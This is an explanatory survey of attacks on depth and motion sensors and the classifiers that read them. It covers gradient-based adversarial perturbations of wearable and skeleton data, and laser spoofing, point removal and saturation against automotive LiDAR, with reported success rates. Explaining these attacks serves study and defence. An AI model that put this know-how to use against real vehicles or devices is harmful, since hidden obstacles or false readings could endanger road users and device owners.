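# Attacks on depth and motion sensors in autonomous vehicles and wearable devices

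## How depth and motion measurements reach a classifier

Depth sensors measure the distance to surrounding surfaces, and motion sensors measure how a device accelerates and turns. Self-driving cars, robots, headsets, phones and smartwatches carry one or both. The sensors' measurements go to classifiers, programs that have learned from examples to attach a label such as "pedestrian" or "climbing stairs" to a set of numbers. An attacker can cause a wrong label by changing the numbers the classifier receives, which is called a feature-level perturbation. An attacker can also use light, sound, radio waves, objects or movement to make the sensor report false measurements, without altering the software.

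Machine-learning researchers studied attacks on classifiers, usually with recorded data, while hardware-security researchers worked largely separately on attacks on sensors, often with no classifier attached. Whether a result from one field applies to the other depends on how a system turns a physical signal into a measurement and then into a label.

### From a physical event to a number

Most sensors share a basic layout. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2020 survey by Yan, Shin and colleagues, describes it as a chain. A stimulus, which is a physical signal such as light or force, reaches a transducer, which turns it into a small electrical signal. Amplifiers enlarge that signal, filters remove unwanted frequencies, and an analog-to-digital converter samples the result and outputs numbers. Passive sensors, such as microphones, respond to stimuli from their surroundings,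 while active sensors emit a signal and measure what comes back.

In their survey, Yan and colleagues write each stage as a function, xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ), where xᵢ is the signal entering stage i and nᵢ is the accompanying noise. Engineers normally treat this noise as accidental, arising from the circuit or the environment. An attacker replaces it with a signal chosen to make the last stage output the value they want. Yan and colleagues call this arrangement a "chain of blind trust" because each component treats its input as valid, whatever its source.

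Cryptography can protect a number on its way from the sensor chip to the computer, but nothing authenticates the measurement itself, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*. Putting the whole chain into one chip with a digital output does not prevent interference either, because researchers have disturbed digital accelerometers and gyroscopes with sound.

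### How depth sensors measure distance

LiDAR is a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses reflected from surrounding surfaces. The light covers the distance twice, out and back, so

range = speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

A lidar pulse returns from a surface 30 meters away after 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the reported distance by 15 centimeters. The lidar unit repeats the measurement in many directions and combines each distance with the direction of its beam to get a 3D position. The positions from one scan form a point cloud. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (2026) analyzes recordings from two spinning units. One has 64 vertical channels, takes 1,024 samples per channel on each turn, and turns ten times a second, which allows about 655,000 readings per second.

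A lidar counts a flash of light as a returning pulse only if the signal crosses a threshold. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) describes the usual automotive circuit, in which a comparator checks the amplified signal against a reference voltage and a time-to-digital converter records when the signal crosses it. Some units digitize the whole waveform instead, which produces more data and uses more power. Sunlight also makes the signal fluctuate, so the threshold has to be well above the fluctuations. Guo sets it at five times their standard deviation, where a single comparison triggers falsely less than three times in ten million. A detection window of 4 microseconds, long enough for a surface 600 meters away, holds 400 comparisons. Even for the weakest pulse that Guo counts as detectable, one that crosses the threshold half the time, 99.977 percent of the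 resulting readings are correct.

That figure applies only to random noise. An attacker can send the detector a pulse that crosses the same threshold, and the circuit will record its arrival like any other pulse's unless the unit randomizes or marks its own pulses, as some newer units do.

LiDAR measurements can also be wrong without an attack. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) notes that received power falls with the square of distance, that fog, rain, dust and snow scatter and absorb the light, and that strong sunlight or another vehicle's LiDAR can interfere with the return. A single beam can produce several returns, which leaves its range ambiguous. A less common type of LiDAR emits a continuous beam of changing frequency and compares the returning light with a reference copy. This reduces interference from the sun and other lasers but requires a higher-quality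 laser.

Time-of-flight cameras apply the timing principle to a whole image at once. Some time a pulse, while others modulate the light continuously at a frequency f and measure the phase shift φ of the returning wave. The distance is then cφ/(4πf), where c is the speed of light. Phase repeats after a full cycle, so at 20 megahertz an object at 8 meters yields the same phase as one at half a meter, and designers combine several frequencies to tell them apart. *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (Zollhöfer, 2019) describes three typical errors. "Flying pixels" appear at the edges of objects, where light from the foreground and background mixes and produces a distance at which there is no object. Light that bounces off several surfaces produces false distances, and dark materials that return no light leave holes in the image.

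Structured light and stereo matching do not time anything. They use triangulation. A stereo system has two cameras side by side, and software searches for the pixels in both images that show the same point. The nearer the point, the larger the shift between the two images:

distance = focal length × spacing of the cameras ÷ shift.

Blank walls and dim rooms give the software nothing to match, and repeated patterns lead it to match the wrong points. Structured light replaces one of the two cameras with a projector that casts a known pattern of infrared dots or stripes, so that even a blank wall has features. However, strong sunlight washes out the pattern, and shiny, dark and transparent surfaces distort it or fail to reflect it to the camera. Depth readings are also missing from a thin rim along objects, where the camera sees a surface that the projector's light does not reach.

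In both methods, a distant point produces only a small shift, so a fixed error in measuring that shift causes a depth error that grows with the square of distance. Khoshelham and Oude Elberink (2012), in *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications*, measured this on Microsoft's first Kinect, a structured-light camera, and found random errors from a few millimeters up to about 4 centimeters at maximum range. According to *A Versatile Method for Depth Data Error Estimation in RGB-D Sensors*, they scanned a flat part of a door, fitted a plane to the points, and took each point's distance from the plane as its error.

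### How motion sensors measure movement

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration with accelerometers and rotation with gyroscopes. An accelerometer contains a tiny mass m on springs. When the casing accelerates, the mass lags behind by a distance x, and the springs pull on it with a force kx, where k is their stiffness. By Newton's second law, this force equals ma, so the acceleration is a = kx/m (Adib, *Inertial Sensing & Acoustic Attacks*, MIT lecture slides). To find x, the chip uses the mass as one plate of a capacitor. Capacitance depends on the gap between the plates, so the chip can work out x from the change in capacitance.

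An accelerometer infers acceleration from the displacement of a mass on springs, and the inference holds only if acceleration caused the displacement. Because of gravity, an accelerometer lying still on a table reads an upward acceleration of 1 g, and one in free fall reads zero. Sound near the resonant frequency of the mass and springs can also move the mass.

A gyroscope measures angular velocity, in degrees per second. Software adds up these readings over time to work out which way a device points, so small errors add up too. A constant error of a tenth of a degree per second becomes six degrees after a minute. This accumulated error, called drift, is the usual reason for checking an inertial measurement unit (IMU) against another sensor.

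### Two typical classifiers

A vehicle's 3D object detector takes a point cloud and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence score. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, names PointPillars and PointRCNN as examples. PointPillars sorts the points into vertical columns above a grid on the ground, computes a set of learned features for each column, and treats the grid as an image. A convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every position, then proposes boxes, and the software discards those that score too low. Later stages normally use the boxes without going back to the points.

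A false bounding box must also affect later modules before it can cause an accident. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces how errors pass from perception and localization through planning and control to a physical effect, and lists conditions an error must meet to pass from one module to the next. A false car that appears in only one scan may not make the vehicle brake.

Human activity recognition classifies what a person is doing, such as walking or climbing stairs, from sensor data. The usual input is a short window of the six IMU signals, three of acceleration and three of angular velocity. Ahmad and Khan (2019), in *Human Action Recognition Using Deep Multilevel Multimodal (M2) Fusion*, turned each window into an image by stacking the signals as rows. They repeated the signals in an order that put every signal next to every other at least once, which took 24 rows. Each row held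 52 samples, about one second at 50 readings per second. One convolutional network extracted features from this image, and a second extracted features from depth camera images. The system merged both sets of features and passed them to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin.

The two sensors are worth combining because they fail in different circumstances. A depth camera captures the posture of the whole body but depends on viewpoint and works only where it points. An IMU works in the dark and anywhere the wearer goes, but it drifts and records only the limb that carries it. In a follow-up paper, *CNN based Multistage Gated Average Fusion (MGAF) for Human Action Recognition*, Ahmad and Khan (2020) merged the two streams at every layer of the network, using learned weights to set how much each stream contributed at each position. Accuracy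 rose by 1.5 percent on average over the previous best methods, with about half the computation. Newer recognizers often use other architectures, but short windows of the same six signals remain a standard input.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that an attacker could switch an image classifier's answer at will with changes too small for a person to notice. If a classifier f correctly labels an input x as y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must equal one particular wrong label.

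Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. Changing one number by ε has almost no effect, but changing ten thousand numbers by ε, each in the direction that favors the wrong answer, adds up to a large shift. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. More than a decade of proposed defenses has not removed the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title through mathematical analysis.

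The limit ε made sense for photographs, where people overlook small changes, but it fits depth and motion data less well. People don't normally inspect a smartwatch's acceleration trace, so a large change can pass unnoticed. A tiny change may also be impossible to produce with any physical signal.

Attacks also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and gray-box for anything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. NIST justifies the strong assumption in white-box tests as a way to measure the worst case.

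These definitions of white-box and black-box concern the attacker's knowledge of the model, but hardware researchers use the same terms for knowledge of the sensor. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, class sound attacks on accelerometers as white-box because the attacker must know the target's resonant frequency. They class blinding an optical sensor with a strong laser as black-box because every optical sensor saturates. An attacker can know everything about a published model and nothing about the sensor that feeds it, or the reverse, so the term "black-box attack" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to the model or the sensor. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, black-box attacks on vehicles mostly target cameras, and most LiDAR attacks assume white-box knowledge.

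### Where an attacker can act

The first place an attacker can intervene is the scene itself, for example by placing an object by the road or by wearing another person's device and imitating their walk. The sensor still measures the scene accurately, and the error occurs in later processing. Yan and colleagues exclude such cases from their survey for this reason. Their example is a hairdryer pointed at a thermometer, where the reading is accurate for the air around the probe, so a better thermometer would not help.

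An attacker can also use signal injection, which adds energy such as light, sound or radio waves to make the sensor report a false value. An in-band attack uses the quantity the sensor is designed to measure, for example by sending extra laser pulses into a LiDAR's detector. An out-of-band attack uses a different quantity, such as sound against an accelerometer or radio waves against the wiring behind a transducer. The distinction affects the defense because a designer can shield an accelerometer from sound and still let it measure acceleration, but a LiDAR that blocked laser light at its own wavelength could not measure depth.

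Researchers use the terms "in-band" and "out-of-band" inconsistently. Xiao and colleagues found that some earlier authors took "band" to mean a range of frequencies, while others borrowed the word from network communication. Their own definition of out-of-band includes signals of the kind a sensor measures but outside its designed range, such as ultrasound into a microphone or a laser bright enough to saturate a camera. Both examples are in-band if attacks are classified simply by the physical quantity the attacker uses. Xiao and colleagues treat false LiDAR pulses as in-band, as do Giechaskiel and Rasmussen.

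After the converter, the measurements are ordinary data. Malicious software on a phone, or an intruder on a vehicle's internal network, could replace or alter them in transit, an attack called data injection. Cryptography does work against this attack, because it lets a receiver check that a message came unchanged from the sensor. An attacker who gets past that check can write any value without needing lasers or loudspeakers.

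The last place to attack is the classifier's input, after software has turned the raw readings into grids, windows or images. Most research on adversarial examples starts by editing this input in memory, often without explaining how an attacker would gain access to it. These edits can produce inputs that no sensor could. In Ahmad and Khan's image of an IMU window, for example, copies of each signal fill three to five of the 24 rows. Editing the image can change just one copy, whereas disturbing the sensor changes every copy in the same way. Similarly, a false pulse can move a point in a point cloud along its beam, but not sideways into a gap between beams.

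## Changing the classifier's input directly

An attacker who can edit a classifier's input does not need to interfere with the sensor. To succeed with a feature-level perturbation, the attacker must work out which numbers to change, in which direction and by how much.

Researchers usually cap the size of the change with one of three measures. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ₀ norm is the count of numbers changed. A limit of ε on the ℓ∞ norm lets an attacker change every number by up to ε. The significance of a given ε depends on how the software scales the data. If accelerations run from -1 to 1, ε = 0.5 lets every reading shift by a quarter of the full range. For the same change per reading, the ℓ₂ norm grows with the number of readings, so the same ℓ₂ value can mean a drastic change to a short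 window or a slight change to a long one.

An attack is untargeted if it succeeds by causing any wrong label, and targeted if it must cause a specific one. An untargeted attack is enough to make a fitness tracker miscount. A thief who wants a stolen phone to accept their walk as the owner's needs a targeted attack, which is usually much harder.

### Computing a perturbation

The standard attacks use the same loss function as training. This loss, J(x, y), measures how badly the model's answer for input x fits the label y. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker adjusts the input and keeps the model fixed. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the input increases.

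The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in their 2014 paper, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every number with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient for the desired label t and moves the other way, to reduce the loss for that label:

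x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

The gradient describes the loss only close to x, and the best direction may change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many steps of a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x + δₖ, y)), −ε, ε).

The clip function cuts back any entry that exceeds the limit. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit, and an attacker can restart it several times. The basic iterative method (BIM) is the same procedure starting from x itself.

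The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest change that produces the chosen error. In its ℓ₂ form, it minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x + δ) − zₜ(x + δ), −κ),

where zᵢ is the score the network gives class i before it converts scores to probabilities. The second term is positive as long as some other class outscores the target t, and it stops falling once t leads by a margin κ. The constant c sets how heavily failure counts against size, and the attacker normally tries several values. This search takes longer than PGD but tends to find much smaller changes.

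All of these attacks need the gradient, and so they need the model's parameters or a close copy of the model.

### When the attacker has the model

*STAR-RL* (Kurniawan, 2026) ran all three attacks against the same activity classifier. The data came from MHEALTH, a public dataset of ten people performing 12 activities with devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. The devices recorded 23 channels: acceleration at all three sites, rotation and magnetic field at the wrist and ankle, and two ECG (heart signal) channels at the chest. The classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. It correctly labeled 94.2 percent of unaltered ten-second windows. The goal of each attack was to make it give a chosen wrong label on 500 test windows.

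| Attack | Targeted success | Average ℓ₂ change | Typical change per reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 6.00% | 32.17 | 0.30 |
| PGD | 88.60% | 19.74 | 0.18 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 69.00% | 5.32 | 0.05 |
| STAR-RL | 95.20% | 33.66 | 0.31 |

The last column is the ℓ₂ change divided by the square root of 11,500, the number of readings in a window, and is measured in standard deviations of each channel. The averages cover only successful attempts, which makes Carlini-Wagner's average somewhat low because the attack failed on the harder windows. It still changed the classifier's output to a chosen label in more than two-thirds of attempts, with a typical change of a twentieth of a standard deviation.

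STAR-RL uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to choose among four variants of these attacks and adjust their limits. It beat PGD by 6.6 percentage points, but its average change was 70 percent larger, and PGD might have closed the gap if allowed changes of the same size. STAR-RL also targets the wrong label that the classifier already rates most likely. Without that choice, its success rate fell to 89.80 percent, and an attacker who needs one specific label doesn't have this option. Kurniawan presents the method as stealthy because it concentrates changes on the noisier gyroscopes and magnetometers. However, those sensors supply 12 of the 23 channels and received 51.35 percent of the squared change, slightly less than the 52.2 percent they would have received from an even spread.

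In practice, the attacker would need to know the model's parameters and be able to change the data from all three devices, for instance by controlling the phone or server that collects it.

Single-step attacks can still be harmful, despite FGSM's 6 percent. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) used FGSM on a small neural network trained on the UCI dataset, in which 30 people carried a phone at the waist. With ε = 0.5 on data scaled from -1 to 1, FGSM caused a wrong label in 95 percent of cases, but the attacker's chosen label, "sitting", in only 37 percent. BIM exceeded 99 percent on both measures.

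Similar attacks work on systems that identify a phone's user. Benegui and Ionescu (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification*, used 1.5-second accelerometer and gyroscope recordings of 50 seated people tapping a screen. They arranged each recording's six signals as an image and trained four convolutional networks, with 4, 6, 9 and 12 layers, to identify the user. The networks misidentified 4 to 8 percent of unaltered recordings. Four attacks from a public toolkit, each searching for a small change instead of using one fixed limit, raised the attacked network's error rate to between 99.5 and 100 percent.

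Benegui and Ionescu counted any misidentification as a success. A misidentification is enough to lock out a phone's owner, but it doesn't show that an attacker could pass as a chosen person. The attacker would also need to alter the image that the app builds from the readings, which requires already having code running inside the app or control of the phone.

### When the attacker does not have the model

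If a company keeps its model secret, an attacker can train a substitute and compute adversarial examples on it. These examples may also fool the real model, a property called transferability.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested it in four ways, using accelerometer windows of 2.56 seconds. Besides UCI and MHEALTH, they used the Daily Log dataset, which was collected from seven people going about their normal routine. The attacker had white-box access to a source model but only black-box access to the target model.

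They first tested whether adversarial examples made for a neural network also fooled five other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees and support vector machines, trained on the same data. Untargeted BIM examples with ε = 0.5 fooled them 84 to 90 percent of the time on UCI and 52 to 80 percent on Daily Log. Targeted examples succeeded 25 to 42 percent of the time on UCI and at most about 6 percent on Daily Log. Carlini-Wagner examples fooled the neural network every time on UCI but the other classifiers only 7 to 44 percent of the time, probably because such small changes barely cross the network's decision boundary.

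These classifiers took 45 statistics computed from each window, and the attack edited the statistics. An attacker would need access to the program after it had computed them. Changing each statistic separately can also produce a combination that no real window has.

The other three tests used convolutional networks on the raw windows. When the source and target networks were trained on data from different people, untargeted examples still transferred well on UCI and MHEALTH, but targeted ones mostly failed. An attacker who develops an attack on recordings of their own movements may therefore be able to disrupt a stranger's device, but will struggle to control its output.

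Targeted examples computed for a chest sensor almost never worked on a model for the ankle, and those from the ankle almost never worked on the wrist, but those from the wrist worked on the chest up to 80 percent of the time. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute this to the shorter distance between wrist and chest. They also argue that examples transfer when two models have learned similar features, which they measure by the target model's accuracy on the source's data. That accuracy was 24 percent for the wrist and chest, against 19 and 20 percent for the other pairs, which is a small difference given how much more often the examples succeeded. With only three pairs tested, the cause remains unclear.

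The untargeted scores in this test are also hard to interpret. The ankle model labels only 19 percent of unaltered chest windows correctly. The paper defines success as any wrong answer, which would put the score at about 81 percent before any attack. It reports 0 to 40 percent, so the score must measure something else, probably how often the attack changes the target model's original answer.

Transfer between datasets was weakest. From UCI to MHEALTH, no targeted example worked at any perturbation limit, and untargeted success peaked at 40 percent with ε = 0.9, which allows shifts of almost half the full range. From Daily Log to UCI, targeted success reached about 12 percent, but this may not be transfer. With ε = 0.1, FGSM produced "sitting" in 0.4 percent of cases on the source network and 11.5 percent on the target. The target model probably classifies many Daily Log windows as "sitting"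 even without an attack.

Transfer also depends on the attack. Benegui and Ionescu tried each network's adversarial examples on the other three. Examples from DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary, left the other networks' error rates at 5 to 9 percent, about the same as without an attack. Examples from a saliency map attack, which changes the inputs that most influence the answer, produced error rates of 31 to 93 percent. This was an easy case for transfer because all four networks had learned from the same recordings of the same people.

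*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) considers a device that sends motion data to a cloud service for classification. A second neural network, the generator, alters each window before upload. Chathoth and Lee used the classifier's outputs to train the generator to make the classifier return a chosen label while keeping the change small. The attack succeeded on 97 percent of UCI windows and 98 percent of windows from MotionSense, a dataset recorded with an iPhone. On a gait authentication system, which decides whether two walking recordings come from the same person, it succeeded 91 percent of the time. The average change to a reading was between 0.08 and 0.22 in the units of each dataset.

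Chathoth and Lee compared these results with random noise. Random changes of up to 1 in either direction succeeded on 7 percent of gait samples but on 67 percent of UCI windows, so a high success rate on UCI is less impressive unless the change is small, as it was here.

The attack's success also depended on the generator's training data. When the generator was trained on a tenth of the data, none of it used to train the classifier, the success rate stayed at 95 percent or more on activity recognition but fell to 54 percent on gait recognition. Even after the gait classifier was retrained on altered samples, a newly trained generator succeeded 87 percent of the time.

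Chathoth and Lee call this a black-box backdoor attack, but both terms are doubtful. In a backdoor attack, the attacker normally tampers with the model during training, which does not happen here. "Black-box" is doubtful because their training procedure passes gradients from the classifier's output back to the generator, which ordinarily requires the classifier's parameters. If a cloud service returned only labels, the attacker would have to estimate the gradients from many queries or train a substitute model. The attacker's ability to change the input is more plausible here than in most of these experiments, because malicious software on the user's phone or watch could alter the data before upload.

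### When the attacker controls one sensor

A wearable system may combine several devices, and an attacker may control only one of them. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022) studies this case with an earlier LSTM classifier on MHEALTH. The attacker knows the model and has compromised the ankle device, so they can read and change its nine channels but have no access to the other 14.

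A generator network takes the ankle readings and outputs changes to them. Training it is difficult because the classifier's output also depends on the chest and wrist readings. Kurniawan and colleagues first gave the generator the true readings from all the sensors during training, but not during the attack. The attack then succeeded in more than half of the time slots for every pair of real and chosen activities. The hardest case was making jogging look like running, while every attempt to make arm raising look like knee bending worked.

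A real attacker would rarely have those recordings. Kurniawan and colleagues therefore trained another network on recordings of other people to estimate the missing readings from the ankle data. The attack succeeded less often when this network was trained on five people, and less often still with three. Even with three, changing arm raising to walking usually worked, because the classifier relies mainly on the ankle sensor to recognize walking. Most attempts to change arm raising to jogging or jumping failed. An attacker with one sensor can most easily fake the activities for which the classifier relies on that sensor.

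The ankle was a favorable place to start because a model using only the ankle device recognized every activity at least 88 percent of the time, while a model using only the wrist device missed nearly half of the walking. Kurniawan and colleagues set ε to 0.3 but do not state how they scaled the readings, so the size of the changes is hard to judge.

*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the test to all eight sensor groups in MHEALTH, one at a time. The attack runs a version of PGD, then Carlini-Wagner if that fails. In up to 4,800 attempts, it produced the chosen label 96.46 percent of the time. Success ranged from 91.00 percent with the wrist magnetometer to 99.83 percent with the ankle accelerometer. It was 92.33 percent with the ECG, which does not measure movement.

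The preprint's figures suggest that the changes were large, although it describes them as stealthy. The limit was ε = 0.6 on data described as scaled from 0 to 1, so a reading could shift by more than half the range. A three-axis sensor supplies 1,500 readings per window, and moving all of them by 0.6 gives an ℓ₂ change of 0.6 × √1500, or about 23.2. The reported average is 23.1, so the attack typically moved almost every reading as far as the limit allowed. The preprint gets a change of only 1.7 percent by dividing 23.1 by a data range of 1,359.75, which cannot be the range of data scaled from 0 to 1. The result is good evidence that an attacker who can freely edit one sensor's readings can determine the classifier's answer, but it is poor evidence that small edits are enough.

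The two attacks also require different access. Once trained, Kurniawan and colleagues' generator needs access only to the compromised device, and they cite an earlier attack on a fitness tracker as a sign that such a compromise is realistic. The hybrid attack changes one sensor's readings but computes its gradient from the whole window, including the other sensors' readings, so the attacker would need to read everything that reaches the classifier. The attack takes 2.4 seconds per window on average, and the attacker would need to hold the data back while the calculation runs.

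### Body skeletons from depth cameras

Many systems that recognize actions from depth images first extract a skeleton, a list of the 3D positions of the body's joints in each frame, and then classify its movement. An attacker who can edit this list can move each joint separately.

Unlike an acceleration trace, a skeleton is easy for a person to check. Small independent changes to the joint positions make the joints tremble, the bones change length and the feet slide across the floor. In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier attacks left such visible flaws because they kept the altered movement close to the original without checking whether it still looked like human motion.

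The attack uses a diffusion model, a network that learns what natural movement looks like by being trained to remove noise from recorded movements. The attacker picks a wrong label at random and adds noise to both the original movement and the current altered version. The diffusion model then estimates the clean version of each, using the true label for the original and the wrong label for the altered version. The difference between the two estimates gives the next change. The process repeats until the classifier gives any wrong answer, so the attack is untargeted even though it is guided by one wrong label. The attacker needs the classifier's decisions but not its gradient.

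Chang and colleagues tested it on recent classifiers protected by randomized smoothing, a defense that adds noise to the input and combines the answers. Its average success rate was 100 percent on 100STYLE, a dataset of walking and other movement styles, and 99.82 percent on HDM05, a dataset of general actions. SMART, an earlier attack on skeleton data, achieved 34 and 73 percent with the same number of steps. On 100STYLE, bone lengths varied about a fifth as much as under a repeated version of FGSM, and the movement was far smoother.

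Both of those datasets came from motion-capture systems, which produce cleaner skeletons than depth cameras. The third dataset, NTU60, came from depth cameras, and there the attack's advantage in quality largely disappeared. The attack still succeeded every time, but repeated FGSM succeeded 95 percent of the time with nearly the same smoothness and bone variation. Its altered movements also matched the distribution of real ones more closely, scoring 3.73 against 10.50 on a measure where lower is better. Skeletons from depth cameras already jitter, so a simple attack may be hard to tell from ordinary sensor noise.

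Either attack requires replacing the joint positions after the software extracts them and before the classifier receives them, so the attacker must control the computer or the connection between the two programs. Chang and colleagues' attack can work without access to the model's parameters, but it needs repeated answers from the classifier and enough recorded movement to train the diffusion model. Even if the altered skeleton looks natural, a person might not be able to perform the movement and have a camera record the same joint positions.

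None of these experiments attacked a classifier that combines depth and inertial data, such as Ahmad and Khan's. The MHEALTH results show that an attacker who controls one body-worn sensor can make several fail together, but those sensors fed a single model whose parameters the attacker knew.

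## Laser and electromagnetic attacks on LiDAR

An attacker with no access to a vehicle's computer can still shine a laser at its LiDAR from the roadside. The attacker does not need to know anything about the model that processes the points, but has far less control than someone who edits the data, because a false pulse can move a point only along the LiDAR's beam.

How much an attacker can achieve within that limit depends mostly on how well they can predict when the LiDAR will fire.

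### Adding points

The simplest attack is a relay, which Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015) demonstrated in a laboratory in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. The attacker picks up the LiDAR's pulse and sends one back. If the attacker is at distance D and the equipment adds a delay t, the LiDAR reports a point at

distance = D + ct ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light. A relay requires no knowledge of the scan pattern. However, the false point can never be closer than the attacker, and it always lies in the attacker's direction, so a car would reach the attacker's equipment before it reached the false object.

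To make a false point appear closer than the attacker, the attacker must predict when the LiDAR will fire. A false pulse for a point at distance r has to arrive 2r/c after the LiDAR fires, where c is the speed of light, so an attacker at distance D must send it (2r − D)/c after the LiDAR fires. An attacker 100 meters away who wants a false object at 20 meters must therefore fire 200 nanoseconds before the LiDAR does. This is possible with first-generation LiDARs because they fire in a fixed sequence. An attacker who knows the sequence can detect one pulse and work out when the next ones will leave and in which directions. This method, called synchronized injection, is a white-box attack on the sensor.

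Studies of injection usually assumed that an attacker could reproduce a planned pattern of points, an ability called chosen-pattern injection, but nobody had measured this ability. Attackers could also inject only about 10 false points in 2017 and about 200 in 2020, while a car just ahead produces about 2,000. They therefore had to look for sparse patterns that a particular model would mistake for a car.

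In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested injection with better optics and electronics. Against the VLP-16, a first-generation spinning LiDAR with 16 vertical channels, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, at distances of up to 10 meters. Individual points were off by about 10 centimeters, and the whole pattern moved back and forth by about 35 centimeters from one scan to the next. That is accurate enough to imitate the full visible surface of a nearby car, so the attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the object-detection model.

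Almost all earlier experiments had used the VLP-16, but when Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDARs, three of them first-generation, they found chosen-pattern injection feasible only on that model. The VLP-32c, a first-generation model from the same manufacturer, registered even more false points. But it fires two lasers at once, and the attacker's beam is too wide to hit one detector without the other, so the false points always came in pairs at the same distance. The new-generation sensors either randomize the timing of their pulses or mark the pulses, and both measures prevent an attacker from synchronizing with the sensor.

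### Removing points

Hiding a real object from a LiDAR can be more dangerous than making it detect a fake one, and it requires less precision. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju et al., 2022) showed how to hide objects with synchronized laser pulses. Most LiDARs, or the driving software that uses them, discard readings below a minimum distance because very short flight times are unreliable. The attacker times a strong pulse to arrive almost immediately after the LiDAR fires. The LiDAR records that pulse instead of the weaker real echo and computes a distance below the minimum, so the LiDAR or the software discards the point.

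Sato and colleagues removed 6,621 points from a VLP-16 scan this way, about 97 percent of those in the affected area. The method also worked on the VLP-32c, because paired firing does not matter when the attacker wants every point to end up in the same place. It requires the same knowledge of the firing sequence as synchronized injection, and a minimum distance to exploit. One of the nine LiDARs, the XT32, has no such minimum because it can measure down to zero.

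A saturation attack requires no timing. The attacker aims a strong continuous beam at the detector so that it can no longer pick out the echoes. This requires knowing only the LiDAR's wavelength and position, but it takes a great deal of power. In a 2017 demonstration, the beam hid a metal plate about 40 centimeters across for less than four seconds. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that this kind of jamming also causes an abrupt change in point density, which software can detect, and that it stops working as soon as the beam does.

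High-frequency removal, which Sato and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the continuous beam with pulses that arrive more often than the LiDAR fires. At least one false pulse then coincides with every measurement, whatever the firing sequence. If the attacker sends f pulses per second, each affected point moves to a random distance between zero and c/(2f) along its beam. Some points fall outside the LiDAR's range and disappear, and the rest scatter. Because the attacker cannot choose where the points go, this method can destroy the shape of a real car but cannot create a false one. In an outdoor test, the model from Baidu's Apollo driving software failed to detect five cars for more than ten seconds.

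The study measured injection and high-frequency removal on seven of the nine LiDARs. The injected points come from synchronized pulses for the first two LiDARs in the table and from rapid, unsynchronized pulses for the others. The percentages are the share of points removed within the angle that the laser affected.

| LiDAR | Obstacle for the attacker | Points injected | Points removed by high-frequency pulses |
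| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 (78%) |
| VLP-32c | Paired firing | 9,711 | 8,778 (72%) |
| Horizon | Timing randomization | 19,182 | about 19,200 (80%) |
| Helios 5515 | Timing randomization | 3,203 | 4,108 (25%) |
| L515 | Timing randomization | 321 | about 206,000 (91%) |
| OS1-32 | Timing randomization, unusual wavelength | 28 | 28 (44%) |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 (2%) |

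These counts are a poor measure of how secure each sensor is. The OS1-32 did well because it uses a wavelength for which Sato and colleagues could not buy a powerful enough laser, and that protection would end if such lasers became common. The attacker's beam did not cover all of the Helios's unusually tall field of view, but in the middle, where cars and pedestrians appear, removal worked about as well as on other models. The L515 measures only up to 9 meters, so most of the random distances probably fell beyond its limit, which would explain why it lost so many points and gained so few.

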